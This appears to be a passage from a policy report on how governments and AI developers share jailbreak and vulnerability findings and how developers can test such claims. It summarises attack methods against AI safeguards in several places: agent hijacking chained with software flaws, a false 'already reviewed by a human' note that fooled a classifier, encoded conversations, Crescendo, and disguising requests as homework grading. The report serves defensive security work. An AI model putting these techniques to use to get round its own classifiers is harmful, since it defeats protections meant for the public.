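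NIST, the NSA and CISA followed on 16 October with ten voluntary practices for handling incidents during training and evaluation. National Law Review's *When the AI Agent Goes Off-Script* explains that the agencies defined a "control incident" as significant uninstructed action by an AI agent that compromises its operator's controls. If an outsider's hidden text makes the agent misbehave, the agencies treat the action as instructed, because an adversary directed it. Most jailbreaks are therefore not control incidents, although Michael's planned system is supposed to cover them. One of the ten practices is to set up inbound reporting channels, which would help with outside warnings because someone who finds a problem would know whom to tell.

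The administration has not settled on how hard to press AI companies to report incidents. In October, Clayton's group warned that it would not tolerate delayed notification, and Clayton cited the visa incident as a reason to consider mandatory reporting, according to MeriTalk's *AI Czar Calls New Task Force the ‘Cop on the Beat’*. By its meeting on 12 November, the group was offering incentives. According to Bloomberg's account in Shorouk News, officials urged agencies to limit legal liability for cyber incidents for 12 months so that AI companies would report serious ones. The Reuters account in CNA's *Trump's AI task force met Thursday, discussed AI-powered cyberattacks* instead describes protection for banks, energy suppliers and other critical infrastructure. The protection may cover both AI companies and critical infrastructure, or the two news agencies may have heard different versions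 of an unfinished proposal.

On 3 December the task force met the companies that had signed the accord. The companies agreed to form internal teams and hire external auditors to monitor model safety by the end of the year, and to have board committees review compliance by 31 January 2027, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. Officials and companies also discussed cryptography and repeated the government's assessment that recent discoveries by AI companies "do not present an immediate and widespread threat". The White House published that conclusion without the analysis behind it.

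None of this had produced a federal duty to report by the end of November, when Fischer and Presta (2026) wrote in *AI Goes Off Script* that companies still decided how, when and what to disclose. Some state laws are stricter. Since January 2026, California has required large developers to report critical safety incidents to its emergency services office, but it does not require that office to warn developers about their models.

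### Testing by CAISI and UK AISI

Agreements with government testers have the best record of getting usable evidence to developers. CAISI's predecessor signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, which gave it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service notes that the agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests or cover every leading company. Google, Microsoft and xAI have since agreed to give CAISI early access too. UK AISI has similar voluntary arrangements with several developers.

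In 2025, OpenAI learned of security flaws in one of its products through such an agreement. It described them that September in *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI to build more secure AI systems*. CAISI had tested ChatGPT Agent, a version of ChatGPT that operates a browser and a computer for its user, and found two flaws that nobody had known about. Both were conventional software flaws, and OpenAI's other protections at first seemed to make them useless to an attacker. The testers then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that the agent will read. Using this combination, an attacker could take control of the computer the agent was using in that session and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in.

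The attack worked about half the time. CAISI told OpenAI what the flaws were and how the attack combined them, and OpenAI fixed the problem within one business day.

A vaguer warning would probably have taken longer to act on. If an official had said only that ChatGPT Agent had a conventional software flaw that could expose users' accounts, OpenAI's engineers might have found either flaw, seen that another protection blocked it, and concluded that the official was mistaken. They needed to know that the attack had several steps, one of which was a hijacking. The 50 percent success rate also showed that the attack was repeatable, although it measures how often skilled government testers succeeded, not how often a typical criminal would.

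UK AISI spent several months in 2025 attacking OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI gave it unreleased prototypes of those safeguards, model versions that would not refuse requests, and the written reasoning of the system that monitors conversations. In return, OpenAI received more than a dozen detailed reports. Most small companies could not manage such an exchange, because it takes staff to build the special model versions, answer the testers' questions and fix the problems reported.

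Anthropic published its own account, *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI*, in the same month. Government testers had attacked the classifiers on models such as Claude Opus 4. In one case they got past a classifier by adding a false note that a human had already reviewed the content, and Anthropic patched the flaw. The testers also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful conversations so that the classifiers did not recognise them. Anthropic restructured its safeguards to deal with that whole type of attack. It gave no success rate or repair time, but the redesign presumably took much longer than OpenAI's one business day.

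The testers could share all this easily because they had produced the evidence themselves, on models that the developers had supplied for testing. They had no informant to protect and no third party to consult. The developers could also expect answers to follow-up questions from the people who had run the attacks. An intelligence report about a foreign group has none of these advantages, so the 2025 cases are weak evidence of how well the same agreements would handle one. Both companies also chose what to publish, and they may have picked cases that ended well.

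CAISI is now less well placed to repeat this work. It has about $10 million a year, roughly an eighth of its British counterpart's budget, and no permanent director, according to Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026). It has also stopped publishing its research. Two former officials said that staff had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics told the news agency that findings could be altered or toned down to suit the technology industry, while others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more prominence and money. The arrangement may also make it harder for developers to tell a technical warning from a political one.

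The end of publication mostly hurts companies without an agreement. CAISI tested models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in 2025 and published the results, so DeepSeek could read the criticism. A developer in the same position now may never learn that CAISI has tested its model.

### Anthropic's commitments of 30 June 2026

When the government lifted the export controls, Anthropic announced four commitments that expanded its existing cooperation:

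- **Early access.** For models that materially advance capabilities relevant to national security, designated government partners get early access to both the model and its safeguards. Anthropic's technical staff work alongside the government's evaluators during the tests.
- **Rapid information sharing.** Anthropic investigates significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, notifies the appropriate officials, and shares the new safeguards for independent testing. It also gives them its threat intelligence reports before publication and takes part in the section 2(d) clearinghouse.
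- **Joint research.** Anthropic sets up dedicated teams and provides computing power for government testing and research.
- **A common standard.** Anthropic works with the government and other companies on a voluntary standard for security and evaluation.

Under these commitments, almost all the information goes from Anthropic to the government. Anthropic had earlier complained about verbal evidence, but it did not announce any promise by officials to show it their evidence in return. Having its staff alongside the evaluators may partly make up for this, because an engineer who is in the room when a test succeeds can see the prompt and output directly. This would not help with findings that originate elsewhere, as Amazon's did, or with tests that officials run after release or on classified systems.

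The second commitment lists notifying "appropriate government counterparts" about jailbreaks separately from taking part in the clearinghouse, Gold Eagle. This suggests that Anthropic did not expect Gold Eagle to be the main route for jailbreak reports. The wording lets the company decide which jailbreaks are "significant" and how quickly to report them. Commerce's conditions for lifting the controls are less voluntary, since breaking them could bring back the licence requirement.

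Anthropic also opened a programme on HackerOne, a website where researchers report security flaws to companies, and promised round-the-clock monitoring of its main channels for reporting jailbreaks. An originator can use these routes to send a prompt straight to the engineers who would fix the problem, and officials could too, if they are free to share it.

### Other American channels

CISA published its *AI Cybersecurity Collaboration Playbook* in January 2025. It is a guide to sharing information about AI incidents and vulnerabilities through the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative, CISA's partnership with private companies. A company fills in a checklist on what happened and which systems it affected, and marks how widely CISA may share the answers. CISA can then combine reports from several companies and issue warnings. The playbook is voluntary and deals with unclassified material. Its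 checklists largely follow the form of an ordinary cyber incident, so it would work better for reporting an attack on a developer's servers than for reporting a jailbreak.

The NSA has had an AI Security Center since 2023. The agencies' October practices call it the Super Intelligence Security Center. It publishes guidance on protecting AI systems and works with companies on threats from foreign states. On 5 June 2026 Trump signed a memorandum on AI in national security that gave the centre a part in helping industry secure data centres and advanced AI. The Congressional Research Service says this help could include information sharing, joint testing and technical support. The centre belongs to an intelligence agency and can brief cleared staff, so it is a more natural source than CAISI for a warning about a foreign spy service. Sharing is voluntary for both the centre and the companies.

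The White House's July 2025 *AI Action Plan* proposed an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center (AI-ISAC). Banks, hospitals and electricity companies already have similar centres, where members exchange warnings about attacks. The Department of Homeland Security would lead the new one and share information about AI security threats across critical infrastructure. The plan also called for federal agencies to share known AI vulnerabilities with the private sector "as appropriate", which is close to what a developer in Anthropic's position would want. Gold Eagle now does some of the AI-ISAC's proposed work, but its launch announcement doesn't mention the proposal or indicate whether Gold Eagle replaces it.

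The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 protects companies that use many of these channels. If a company shares a "cyber threat indicator" in the way the Act requires, nobody can sue it for sharing, competitors can exchange such information without breaking antitrust law, and the government must keep the information out of public-records releases. The Act also requires federal agencies to have procedures for sharing classified indicators with people at companies who have security clearances, and for sharing unclassified ones more widely. It does not require companies to share information or to act on what they receive.

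It is uncertain whether a jailbreak counts as an indicator. The Act covers methods of defeating a security control, and defines such controls as protections for the confidentiality, integrity or availability of an information system. A prompt that makes an agent leak its user's passwords fits that definition well, but one that gets a model to explain how to grow a pathogen probably doesn't, since it threatens no computer system. Amazon's jailbreak falls somewhere in between. The classifier it bypassed exists partly to protect other people's systems, but the Act's drafters were thinking about attacks on networks, not about chatbots.

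The Act was in force in early December 2026, but only until 11 December. It lapsed briefly during the 2025 government shutdown (The IT Nerd, 2026, *Congress temporarily extends CISA 2015 through December*). Banks, utilities and other industries want Congress to renew its protections through 2035 (DiMolfetta, 2026, *Industry groups urge Congress to renew cyber threat-sharing law through defense authorization*). The current extension is part of a stopgap funding law, and on 30 November lawmakers had not agreed on a replacement for that law, though another short extension of government funding looked inevitable (CBS News, *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*). If the Act lapses, information that companies have already shared stays protected, but their lawyers may advise them to share less from then on.

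### Sharing between companies

The Frontier Model Forum is an industry body whose members include Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI. In March 2025 it announced that its members had signed an agreement to share information with one another, under confidentiality terms, about vulnerabilities, threats and worrying capabilities in advanced AI. The government has no formal role in the agreement.

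This can still help a developer when the government holds the evidence, because the evidence may have come from another member. Amazon and Anthropic both belong to the forum, and Amazon could give Anthropic the prompts in June 2026 without an official's permission. But a member that finds a flaw in a rival's model may prefer to tell a regulator first, and other companies cannot easily see whether it also told the rival.

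### Britain and the European Union

Britain's other main source is the National Cyber Security Centre, part of the signals intelligence agency GCHQ. It runs a free service that warns British organisations when it detects signs of an attack on their networks. A developer with British servers could learn from it that someone is trying to break in and steal a model. UK AISI, not this service, tests models for jailbreaks. Neither body has a general duty to tell a developer what it knows.

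The EU relies more on law. Under its AI Act, developers of the most capable general-purpose models must report serious incidents to the European Commission's AI Office. A panel of independent scientists can also send the office a reasoned alert about a model, and the Commission can run its own evaluation. If the Commission restricts a model, it must state the exact grounds and, unless the matter is too urgent, first give the developer at least ten working days to respond. These powers only took effect in August 2026, so it isn't yet clear how much detail the Commission will give about its grounds. The Act also leaves national security to member states, so a French or German intelligence agency with a secret finding would not have to follow these rules.

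### Classified material and the companies left out

Developers can receive classified material through the NSA's benchmarking, its security centre, classified testing under CAISI's agreements, and briefings under the 2015 Act, but only if they have staff with clearances. The Frontier Model Forum has no authority to pass on classified information, and CISA's playbook covers only unclassified reports. Officials have not said whether Gold Eagle has a classified part. It could plausibly have one, since the NSA helps with it, but patches have to be public enough for people to install them.

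A small American company could in principle use most of these channels, because the government has not published a minimum company size for any of its own. In practice, the company may have no one with a security clearance and no engineers to spare for months of joint testing, and CAISI has little money to extend testing to more companies. Only members can join the forum's agreement, and the forum admits only companies that build the most advanced models.

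Foreign developers have more trouble using the American channels. US agencies normally give clearances only to American citizens, so a company in Seoul or Paris would need an American subsidiary with cleared staff to receive a classified finding. Section 3(b) doesn't exclude foreign companies, but officials have published no terms explaining how one could apply. A Chinese developer can expect almost nothing from these channels beyond what becomes public. The EU's rules are the most open to outsiders, since they apply to any company that sells a sufficiently capable model in Europe, wherever the company is based.

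| Channel | Who runs it | What moves, and in what form | Direction | Must anyone share? | Classified material? | Who may be shut out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold Eagle, section 2(d) | Treasury, CISA, Department of War | Software vulnerabilities, warnings, patches; no stated role for jailbreaks | Both ways | No | Not stated | Foreign developers, probably |
| Classified benchmark, section 3(a) | NSA | Assessments of cyber capability, in no fixed form | Government to developer, "as appropriate" | No | Yes | Anyone without cleared staff |
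| Early access, section 3(b) | Treasury, NSA, CISA | Access to models for up to 30 days | Developer to government | No | Yes, in the NSA's tests | Companies that haven't seen the unpublished terms |
| Planned incident reporting | Super Intelligence Force | Reports of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks | Developer to government | Not yet; under consideration | Not stated | Unclear until officials publish the design |
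| CAISI agreements | US Commerce Department | Model access; detailed test findings | Both ways | Only as each agreement provides | Yes, in some testing | Companies with no agreement |
| UK AISI agreements | British government | Model access; detailed test reports | Both ways | Only as each agreement provides | Not in the 2025 examples | Companies with no agreement |
| Anthropic's June commitments | Anthropic | Models, safeguards, jailbreak notices, threat reports | Mostly developer to government | Self-imposed | Not stated | All other developers |
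| Collaboration playbook | CISA | Incident checklists and warnings | Both ways | No | No | Few, though it suits network attacks best |
| AI Security Center | NSA | Guidance, threat information, technical help | Both ways | No | Yes | Anyone without cleared staff, for secret material |
| AI-ISAC (proposed) | Homeland Security | AI security threats | Among critical infrastructure operators and government | No | Not stated | Everyone, until it opens |
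| 2015 Act (until 11 December 2026 unless renewed) | Congress sets the rules; agencies and companies share | Cyber threat indicators | Both ways, and between companies | No | Yes, to cleared staff | Few, but many jailbreaks may not qualify |
| Frontier Model Forum | Member companies | Vulnerabilities, threats, capabilities of concern | Between companies | Only as the agreement provides | No | Non-members |
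| National Cyber Security Centre | British government | Warnings of attacks on networks | Government to company | No | Not through the free service | Organisations outside Britain |
| EU AI Act | European Commission | Incident reports; grounds for restrictions | Both ways | Yes, on both sides | National security falls outside the Act | Developers of less capable models |

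## Getting a usable account of a finding that cannot be shown in full

None of the American channels requires an official to explain a warning, so a developer has to ask. Asking for particular items will usually get more than asking for "the evidence", because an official who can't release a whole file may still be allowed to release one page or answer one question about it.

The developer should put its requests in writing. No published record establishes whether Anthropic refused to fix the Fable 5 jailbreak. A dated email asking for the prompt would at least show that the engineers were trying to find the flaw.

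### What to ask for

These are the main requests, from most to least useful:

1. The exact prompts and outputs, with the model version and the number of attempts. Engineers can use them to reproduce the behaviour, try it on other models, search stored conversations for earlier uses, and check that their fix works. An official might refuse because the wording would expose a source, because it belongs to another company, or because it comes from a test that the government wants to reuse. A developer that has seen the test questions could train its model to pass them without making it any safer. That worry applies much less to a single example, so the developer can ask for one if the official won't release the full set.

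2. A supervised demonstration, in which a tester runs the attack while the developer's engineers watch but keep no copy. They can confirm that the behaviour is real and ask the tester to try it on different code or on the public version of the model. They can't rerun it later, so they should also ask for a second demonstration once they have a fix. An official might refuse because watching reveals almost as much as reading, or because the test runs on classified computers.

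3. A written description of what users ask for, what the model returns and how often the attack works. Engineers can write hundreds of test prompts from a good description, though they can't be certain that they have found the same flaw. An official might refuse because a description of a classified finding is itself classified, or because the finding is unsettled and nobody wants to put a mistake on paper.

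4. A severity judgement with its reasons. This won't help engineers find the flaw, but it helps the company decide how drastic its response should be. "Serious, because a novice obtained exploit code that free tools can't produce" is a claim the developer can check, whereas "serious" alone is not. An official could score the finding on Anthropic's draft severity scale without revealing the prompt. He might still refuse if the judgement rests on intelligence about who wants the capability, or if it would reveal the point at which the government acts.

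5. The originator's name. The name alone reveals nothing about the model, but an originator who is willing to talk may supply everything else on this list. An official might refuse because he promised confidentiality, fears that the developer will retaliate, or would be exposing a foreign partner.

The developer can also ask when the test ran and from which account. If the tester used the public version of a model on the developer's servers, the prompt may still be in the developer's records, and engineers could find the exact wording themselves. This won't work if the tester ran a separate copy on government computers. An official may also decide that disclosing the time and account would amount to disclosing the prompt, and refuse.

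### Getting people cleared

If the finding is classified, an official can show it only to people authorised to see it. The *National Industrial Security Program Operating Manual (NISPOM)* (eCFR, 2020), Part 117 of title 32 of the Code of Federal Regulations, sets the rules for companies. An employee needs a personnel clearance, and the company needs a facility clearance, which is the government's determination that the company may have access to classified information.

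A company cannot apply for its own facility clearance. *Entity eligibility determination for access to classified information* (eCFR, section 117.9) requires a government agency or a cleared contractor to sponsor it, and the company must need classified access to meet a legitimate government requirement. An agreement to take part in classified testing might qualify, but wanting to know about flaws in its own model would not. The company must be organised under American law and located in the United States. Its senior manager, security officer and insider-threat official need clearances, and the last two must be US citizens.

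Foreign owners can also prevent a company from qualifying if they have too much influence over it. Cooley GO, a law firm's guide for start-ups, notes that some companies set up separate subsidiaries for government work. That arrangement could make it harder for an AI developer to repair its model. A cleared subsidiary can pass classified information to its parent only if the parent also has a suitable clearance, and the engineers who maintain the model probably work for the parent.

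ISI Defense, which sells compliance services, estimates that getting a facility clearance takes several months and sometimes a year. Nobody publishes an average. The Defense Counterintelligence and Security Agency (DCSA), which handles most facility clearances, won't give a timeline because too many things vary, according to *Getting a Facility Clearance*, a guide on a job board's blog. The agency sets deadlines for the company's paperwork at 20 and 45 days after it accepts the sponsorship. Mistakes add to the delay, and in 2023 DCSA was rejecting more than half of sponsorship packages, as JD Supra reported.

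Better figures exist for personnel clearances. According to ClearanceJobs, DCSA officials told an industry committee in 2026 that a contractor's employee waits an average of 243 days for an initial Top Secret clearance and 197 for a Secret clearance. The final decision, made after the investigation ends, takes more than half of the time for a Secret clearance. The Performance Accountability Council's *Trusted Workforce 2.0 Quarterly Progress Report* (2026) gives 60 days for Top Secret and 40 for Secret, but these figures cover only the investigation and only the fastest 90 percent of cases. The backlog of investigations grew from 98,000 in January 2026 to more than 152,000 by the third quarter of the fiscal year.

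The June dispute over Fable 5 lasted nineteen days, so a developer that waits for a warning before requesting security clearances will be far too late. But the rules also forbid companies from building up a "cache" of cleared employees, and limit requests to the minimum needed for their classified work. In practice, the developers with cleared staff will be those that already do classified work for the government.

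There are some faster routes:

- A company with a facility clearance can hire someone who is already cleared. Transfers within the Department of War take about two days.
- The agency overseeing the company's clearance can grant an applicant temporary access, usually for up to a year, if nothing adverse has turned up.
- An agency can request a limited facility clearance for one narrowly defined agreement or circumstance, if it shows a compelling need and accepts the risk in writing.
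- The Department of Homeland Security can clear people at certain private companies to share cybersecurity information about critical infrastructure. The rules don't specify whether an AI developer qualifies.

The quickest option may be a one-time read-in, in which an agency briefs one person on a specific finding. Part 117 does not limit an agency's separate power to grant access to any individual it designates, so an agency could brief one engineer without putting the whole company through the programme. The general rules on access would still apply, including the requirement for a nondisclosure agreement. The developer can suggest someone but has no right to a read-in. The government publishes no figures on how often agencies agree or how long they take.

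Non-citizens can't get temporary access under the programme. They can get a "limited access authorization" only in rare cases, when a specific government contract urgently needs their unusual skills and no suitable American is readily available. The authorisation doesn't cover Top Secret material, intelligence information or anything a third country's government supplied. If the person who best understands a classifier is not a citizen, they may therefore be unable to learn why it failed.

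### What a cleared employee can do with the finding

Suppose an agency briefs a developer's head of security, who has a security clearance. It tells her that the company's model will write working attack code if a user asks it to grade a student's faulty attempt, and that a foreign group is exploiting this. The engineers who maintain the classifier have no clearances.

She can't tell them, or even add "check homework-marking prompts" to their task list. She also can't tell lawyers the company has hired for a lawsuit unless the agency specifically authorises it. Even if a newspaper prints the finding the next day, she must keep protecting it until the government tells her otherwise.

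She should first ask which parts of the finding are classified. The markings on a classified document are supposed to show this. If the only secret is how the agency learned about the foreign group, the agency may confirm that she can repeat the part about homework.

If the behaviour itself is classified, she can ask for an unclassified summary, one that people without a clearance can read. She may get it sooner if she drafts it herself, on a system approved for classified work, and asks the official to cross out whatever can't be released. Her draft might read: "The model sometimes writes harmful code when a user presents the request as educational assessment. This affects the current public version and works in about half of attempts." This leaves out the foreign group, the agency's source and the exact prompt, but an engineer could start writing tests from it right away. A summary that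 mentioned only "misuse in educational settings" would be easier to approve, but it would be almost useless to the engineer.

If the official declines to release even that much, she can ask him to approve a neutral instruction that tells the engineers what to do but not why. For instance, she could ask them to retest the classifier against twenty common disguises, including fiction, translation and homework marking. They would do a lot of unnecessary work and might not try the right wording, but they would have a reasonable chance of finding the flaw. She needs his approval because a list she wrote in response to the briefing could itself reveal classified information.

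She can also ask the agency to brief one of the engineers on the classified details. That would help with the diagnosis, but the fix could still be a problem. Developers train classifiers on examples, and if the examples reproduce a classified prompt, the training data may be classified as well, in which case the company couldn't keep it on its ordinary servers. Before anyone starts work, she should agree with the agency on what form of the fix the company can install.

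A company that thinks the agency was wrong to classify the finding can challenge the decision. It first asks the agency for a remedy and then files a formal written challenge. If the agency hasn't answered in writing after 60 days, the company asks the body that oversees its clearance for help. If there is still no response after 120 days, it can appeal to an interagency panel. The rules forbid the government from punishing a company for a challenge. The process is too slow for a jailbreak that people are using now, but it could help a developer that would otherwise have to keep a secret about its own product for years.

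The engineers may also find the flaw without her help. Under Part 117, information that a company develops outside a classified contract can be classified only if it incorporates classified information the company already had access to and the government at least partly owns or controls the new information. The company should therefore be able to treat a jailbreak found in routine testing as an ordinary bug. An agency might object that the company did have prior access through its head of security. The company's best answer would be dated records showing that it planned the tests before the briefing and that she had no part in them. Nuclear weapons information is an exception, because the Energy Department can classify even what a private company works out for itself.

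### The nuclear classifier

Anthropic and the National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), the part of the Energy Department responsible for nuclear weapons, have shown that an agency can share usable warning signs without revealing the secrets behind them. Their joint project, which Anthropic described in August 2025, aimed to detect users seeking help with nuclear weapons without blocking students, doctors or people discussing energy policy.

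The work began in April 2024 with NNSA staff testing Claude models in a secure environment. Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info* (2024) reported on the tests that November, a month after President Biden had called for classified safety testing of AI. After about a year of testing, the two sides turned to building a safeguard:

1. NNSA drew on its tests to write a list of indicators that distinguish worrying conversations from harmless ones. It wrote the list at a classification level that allowed it to share the list with Anthropic's team.
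2. Anthropic used the list to build a classifier.
3. Anthropic generated test prompts, some harmful and some benign, using examples from NNSA. There were more than 300, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.
4. Anthropic ran the prompts through the classifier and sent NNSA the results. NNSA checked whether the scores matched the expected labels.
5. Anthropic refined the classifier using NNSA's comments, and they repeated the cycle.

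Because the prompts were artificial, NNSA didn't have to reveal classified information, and Anthropic didn't have to give its users' conversations to the agency.

In preliminary testing, the classifier caught 94.8 percent of the harmful prompts, flagged none of the benign ones, and labelled 96.2 percent of all prompts correctly. Since all the errors were missed harmful prompts, 5.2 percent of the harmful prompts must equal 3.8 percent of the total, which means that about 73 percent of the prompts were harmful. In a set of 300, that would be roughly 220 harmful prompts, of which the classifier missed 11 or 12, and only about 80 benign ones.

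Eighty benign conversations are too few to establish that false alarms are rare. A classifier that wrongly flagged one benign conversation in 50 would have about a one in five chance of getting all 80 right. In real use, most people who mention nuclear weapons are harmless. If 10,000 people discussed the subject and ten of them wanted to build a bomb, that classifier would raise about 200 false alarms and catch nine or ten of the ten.

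After Anthropic began running the classifier on a share of real conversations, the classifier wrongly flagged people who were discussing news from the Middle East. A second system, which reviews several flagged conversations together, correctly classified these conversations as harmless. The classifier also caught Anthropic's own testers, who didn't know it was running. Anthropic judged that the classifier performed well, but published no detection or error rate for real conversations.

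The test also couldn't show what NNSA had left out. If the agency omitted a warning sign because it was too secret to share, the sign would be missing from both the classifier and the test prompts. NNSA's experts could compare the results with what they knew, but they checked only how the classifier handled those prompts.

Anthropic said it would share the approach with the Frontier Model Forum so that other developers could build similar classifiers with NNSA. Outsiders may see little of the detail, because the Forum's *AI-Nuclear Workstream* releases material only after experts review it for dangerous information.

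The method would be harder to apply to Amazon's jailbreak of Fable 5. Nuclear weapons are a distinctive subject, whereas an attacker and a defender may use the same words to ask a model to find bugs in code. The project also took more than a year. An official with an urgent finding could still copy the central steps, which are to write down the warning signs in a form the engineers are allowed to read and then check the engineers' test results against the secret material.

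### Going to the originator

A developer that knows who produced the finding can ask that person or company instead of the official. A private originator that has never received classified information can normally share its own prompts and outputs, unless it has promised someone not to. The developer should request the first items on the list above, and ask what the originator told the government and whether anyone asked it to keep quiet.

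A competitor may be reluctant to help, because it gains if customers lose confidence in the developer's model and because its prompts may reveal how it tests its own models. The developer may also be too quick to dismiss the finding as sabotage. If both companies belong to the Frontier Model Forum, the Forum's information-sharing agreement already sets confidentiality terms for them. Otherwise, they could have an outside security firm reproduce the attack and report only what the developer needs to fix the vulnerability.

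Customers may hold back details for different reasons. A customer that got past a model's safeguards may have broken the terms of service and could fear losing its account if it admits this, so the developer should promise in writing not to punish a good-faith report. The prompt may also contain the customer's private code, particularly if the attack was to ask the model to fix that code. If so, the developer can ask the customer to repeat the attack on public code, which would also show whether the jailbreak works more widely.

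An investor has a financial reason to get the flaw fixed, but also to have people believe it is minor, so outsiders may not trust the investor if it later says the flaw was small. The developer may also hesitate to press a company it depends on for money. If the developer is preparing to sell shares to the public, its lawyers may want to control what it tells one investor about a serious flaw before the others know.

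Several of these difficulties could have arisen between Amazon and Anthropic in June, but Amazon still promptly reported the jailbreak to Anthropic.

Even a cooperative originator can't tell the developer whether officials are relying on its report alone. Anthropic had this problem on 12 June. The developer should go back to the official, identify the report by title and date, and ask whether the government has any other evidence. The official may be able to answer yes or no even if he can't show the developer any of it.

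## Testing a claim about a model without seeing the evidence

While a developer waits for officials to answer its requests, it can run its own tests of the claim, even from a one-sentence description. The steps below are in the order that wastes the least work.

### The procedure

The developer should first turn the warning into a statement that a test could prove wrong. In June 2026 officials told Anthropic, in effect, that someone could get past Fable 5's safeguards by asking it to read a codebase and fix the flaws. Nobody can test that claim, because it leaves out what the model returned and why the output was dangerous. A testable version might read: "When an ordinary user asks the public Fable 5 to review and repair open-source code, at least one attempt in twenty produces working exploit code for a flaw that GPT-5.5 cannot exploit." Each part of this statement could be false on its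 own. If Fable 5 produces the exploit code but GPT-5.5 does too, the safeguards have failed, but attackers gain nothing they couldn't already get from GPT-5.5.

The statement also needs to specify the attacker. Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) advises developers to spell out the skills, tools and resources that an attack requires, and to distinguish novices from well-funded state groups. A jailbreak that takes a specialist three days is a minor worry if the official has teenagers in mind, but a serious one if the concern is a foreign spy service.

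The engineers should define success before anyone runs a prompt. SecurityWeek reported that shortly after Fable 5's launch, a hacker claimed to have jailbroken it, and Anthropic replied that this was not a real jailbreak. More testing can't settle a dispute like that if the two sides define "jailbreak" differently. The developer can send its written definition to the official and ask whether it matches the finding, since even a "no" without explanation is useful.

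Next, the engineers try to reproduce the behaviour from the description, using the same model version and safeguards as the original tester. They should vary the code, the wording and the length of the conversation. Kumari's *Explained* lists several common ways to disguise a request, including role play, coded language and odd spellings. Another is Crescendo, a technique identified by Microsoft that leads a model from harmless questions to a forbidden one in fewer than ten exchanges.

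A single refusal is weak evidence that a claim about a model is false. Katie Moussouris, the security expert Anthropic gave the report to, described the research in CyberScoop's *Cybersecurity experts don’t think Anthropic’s Fable 5 presents a unique threat*. The researchers gave three Claude models batches of open-source code with known vulnerabilities and asked for a security review. Fable 5 refused at first. The researchers then used what she called "a multistep and manual process" to get it to write automated scripts that could test patches. An engineer who tried only the request officials had described would have seen the refusal and wrongly concluded that the claim was false.

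The engineers also have to check which model answered. When a classifier blocks a request to Fable 5, Anthropic's system notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Opus 4.8. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, the testing company Vals AI scored Fable 5 at 93.18 percent on a set of graduate-level science questions when Opus 4.8 retried the ones Fable 5 refused. Counting those refusals as failures cut the score to 55.56 percent. In a jailbreak test, an engineer who missed the switch could report alarming output from Opus 4.8 as a jailbreak of Fable 5.

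Whether or not the engineers reproduce the behaviour, they should give the same task to weaker models and to rivals' models to measure how much more capable their own model is. The comparison is fair only if every model gets the same code, hints and number of attempts.

Then they search the retained usage records for similar requests. If the tester used the public service, the records may contain the original prompt. They may also show that other people have already found the technique. Because the records expire, someone should copy the relevant ones before the search begins.

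An outside tester should repeat the work from the written claim, not from the developer's prompts, which would pass on the developer's blind spots. Someone who only reads a report, as Moussouris did, has checked the reasoning but not the model's behaviour. Independent groups can run these tests. For *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the safety research organisation FAR.AI ran identical attacks on four companies' models and found that the safeguards on Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those on Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each broke for under $300. If the developer is paying, it should agree in advance that the tester may publish an unwelcome result.

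Finally, the developer lists what nobody tested, which might include conversations of more than thirty turns, code in unusual programming languages, and the copy of the model without safeguards that government testers may have used. An official who has seen the secret evidence can read the list and reply "try longer conversations" without revealing the prompt. The list would also help the developer's press office avoid claiming too much, as Anthropic did on 12 June.

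### Anthropic's comparison of June 2026

Anthropic published a comparison of this kind on 30 June, after reviewing the evidence with the government and Amazon. It reported that many less capable models could identify the same vulnerabilities that Fable 5 had identified in Amazon's report. It named three: its own Opus 4.8, OpenAI's GPT-5.5, and the openly available Chinese model Kimi K2.7.

The single exploit demonstration turned out to be easier still. Every model Anthropic tested could produce it:

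- Anthropic's own Haiku 4.5, Sonnet 4.6, Opus 4.6, Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8;
- OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5;
- Kimi K2.7.

If the comparison is right, an attacker who used Amazon's technique for these tasks gained little or no capability, because Kimi K2.7 could have produced the same results.

Anthropic didn't publish its prompts or say how many attempts each model needed, so a reader can't judge how close the other models came to Fable 5. If Haiku 4.5 produced the exploit once in fifty tries and Fable 5 produced it every time, an expert could pick out the good answer from Haiku's fifty but a novice could not, so the jailbreak would help the novice. Anthropic also wrote that "many" models found the vulnerabilities, but that "every" model produced the exploit. Some of the models it tested may therefore not have found all the flaws, and Anthropic doesn't name them.

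A more serious problem is that the task was easy. The code contained known vulnerabilities, and descriptions of some of them may have been in the models' training data. A test that every model passes can't show which models are stronger. The officials worried that the same technique, applied to a harder task, might bring out the abilities that make Mythos dangerous. Engineers could test this by using the technique to ask Fable 5 for flaws that only Mythos can find. Anthropic wrote that the technique "did not expose any unique Mythos-level cyber capabilities", but it didn't describe such a test.

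Anthropic also had an interest in the outcome of its own test. It wanted to put a suspended product back on sale, and it chose the models and how to word the results. Some outsiders agreed with it, including the security experts who had signed the open letter in June. Techzine also judged the jailbreak minor in *As Fable 5 returns, Anthropic wants to write the frontier AI rulebook*, while admitting that it knew very little about the specifics. Amazon is in a better position to confirm or correct the comparison. According to Moussouris, its researchers ran the task on a Claude Opus model as well as on Fable 5, so Amazon should have its own results for at least one weaker model, but it hasn't published them.

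CAISI could also have provided a check, but it doesn't appear to have made any public statement about the safeguards. Press reports of its favourable verdict, such as Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails*, rely on Anthropic's word. CAISI's silence is hard to interpret because administration officials had reportedly told it in June to stop publishing its model evaluations, according to the Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Releases Fable, the US Government Restricts it*. Even a signed endorsement wouldn't settle the question of the capability gain, since safeguards can be very strong overall and still have one serious flaw.

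### What a failed reproduction shows

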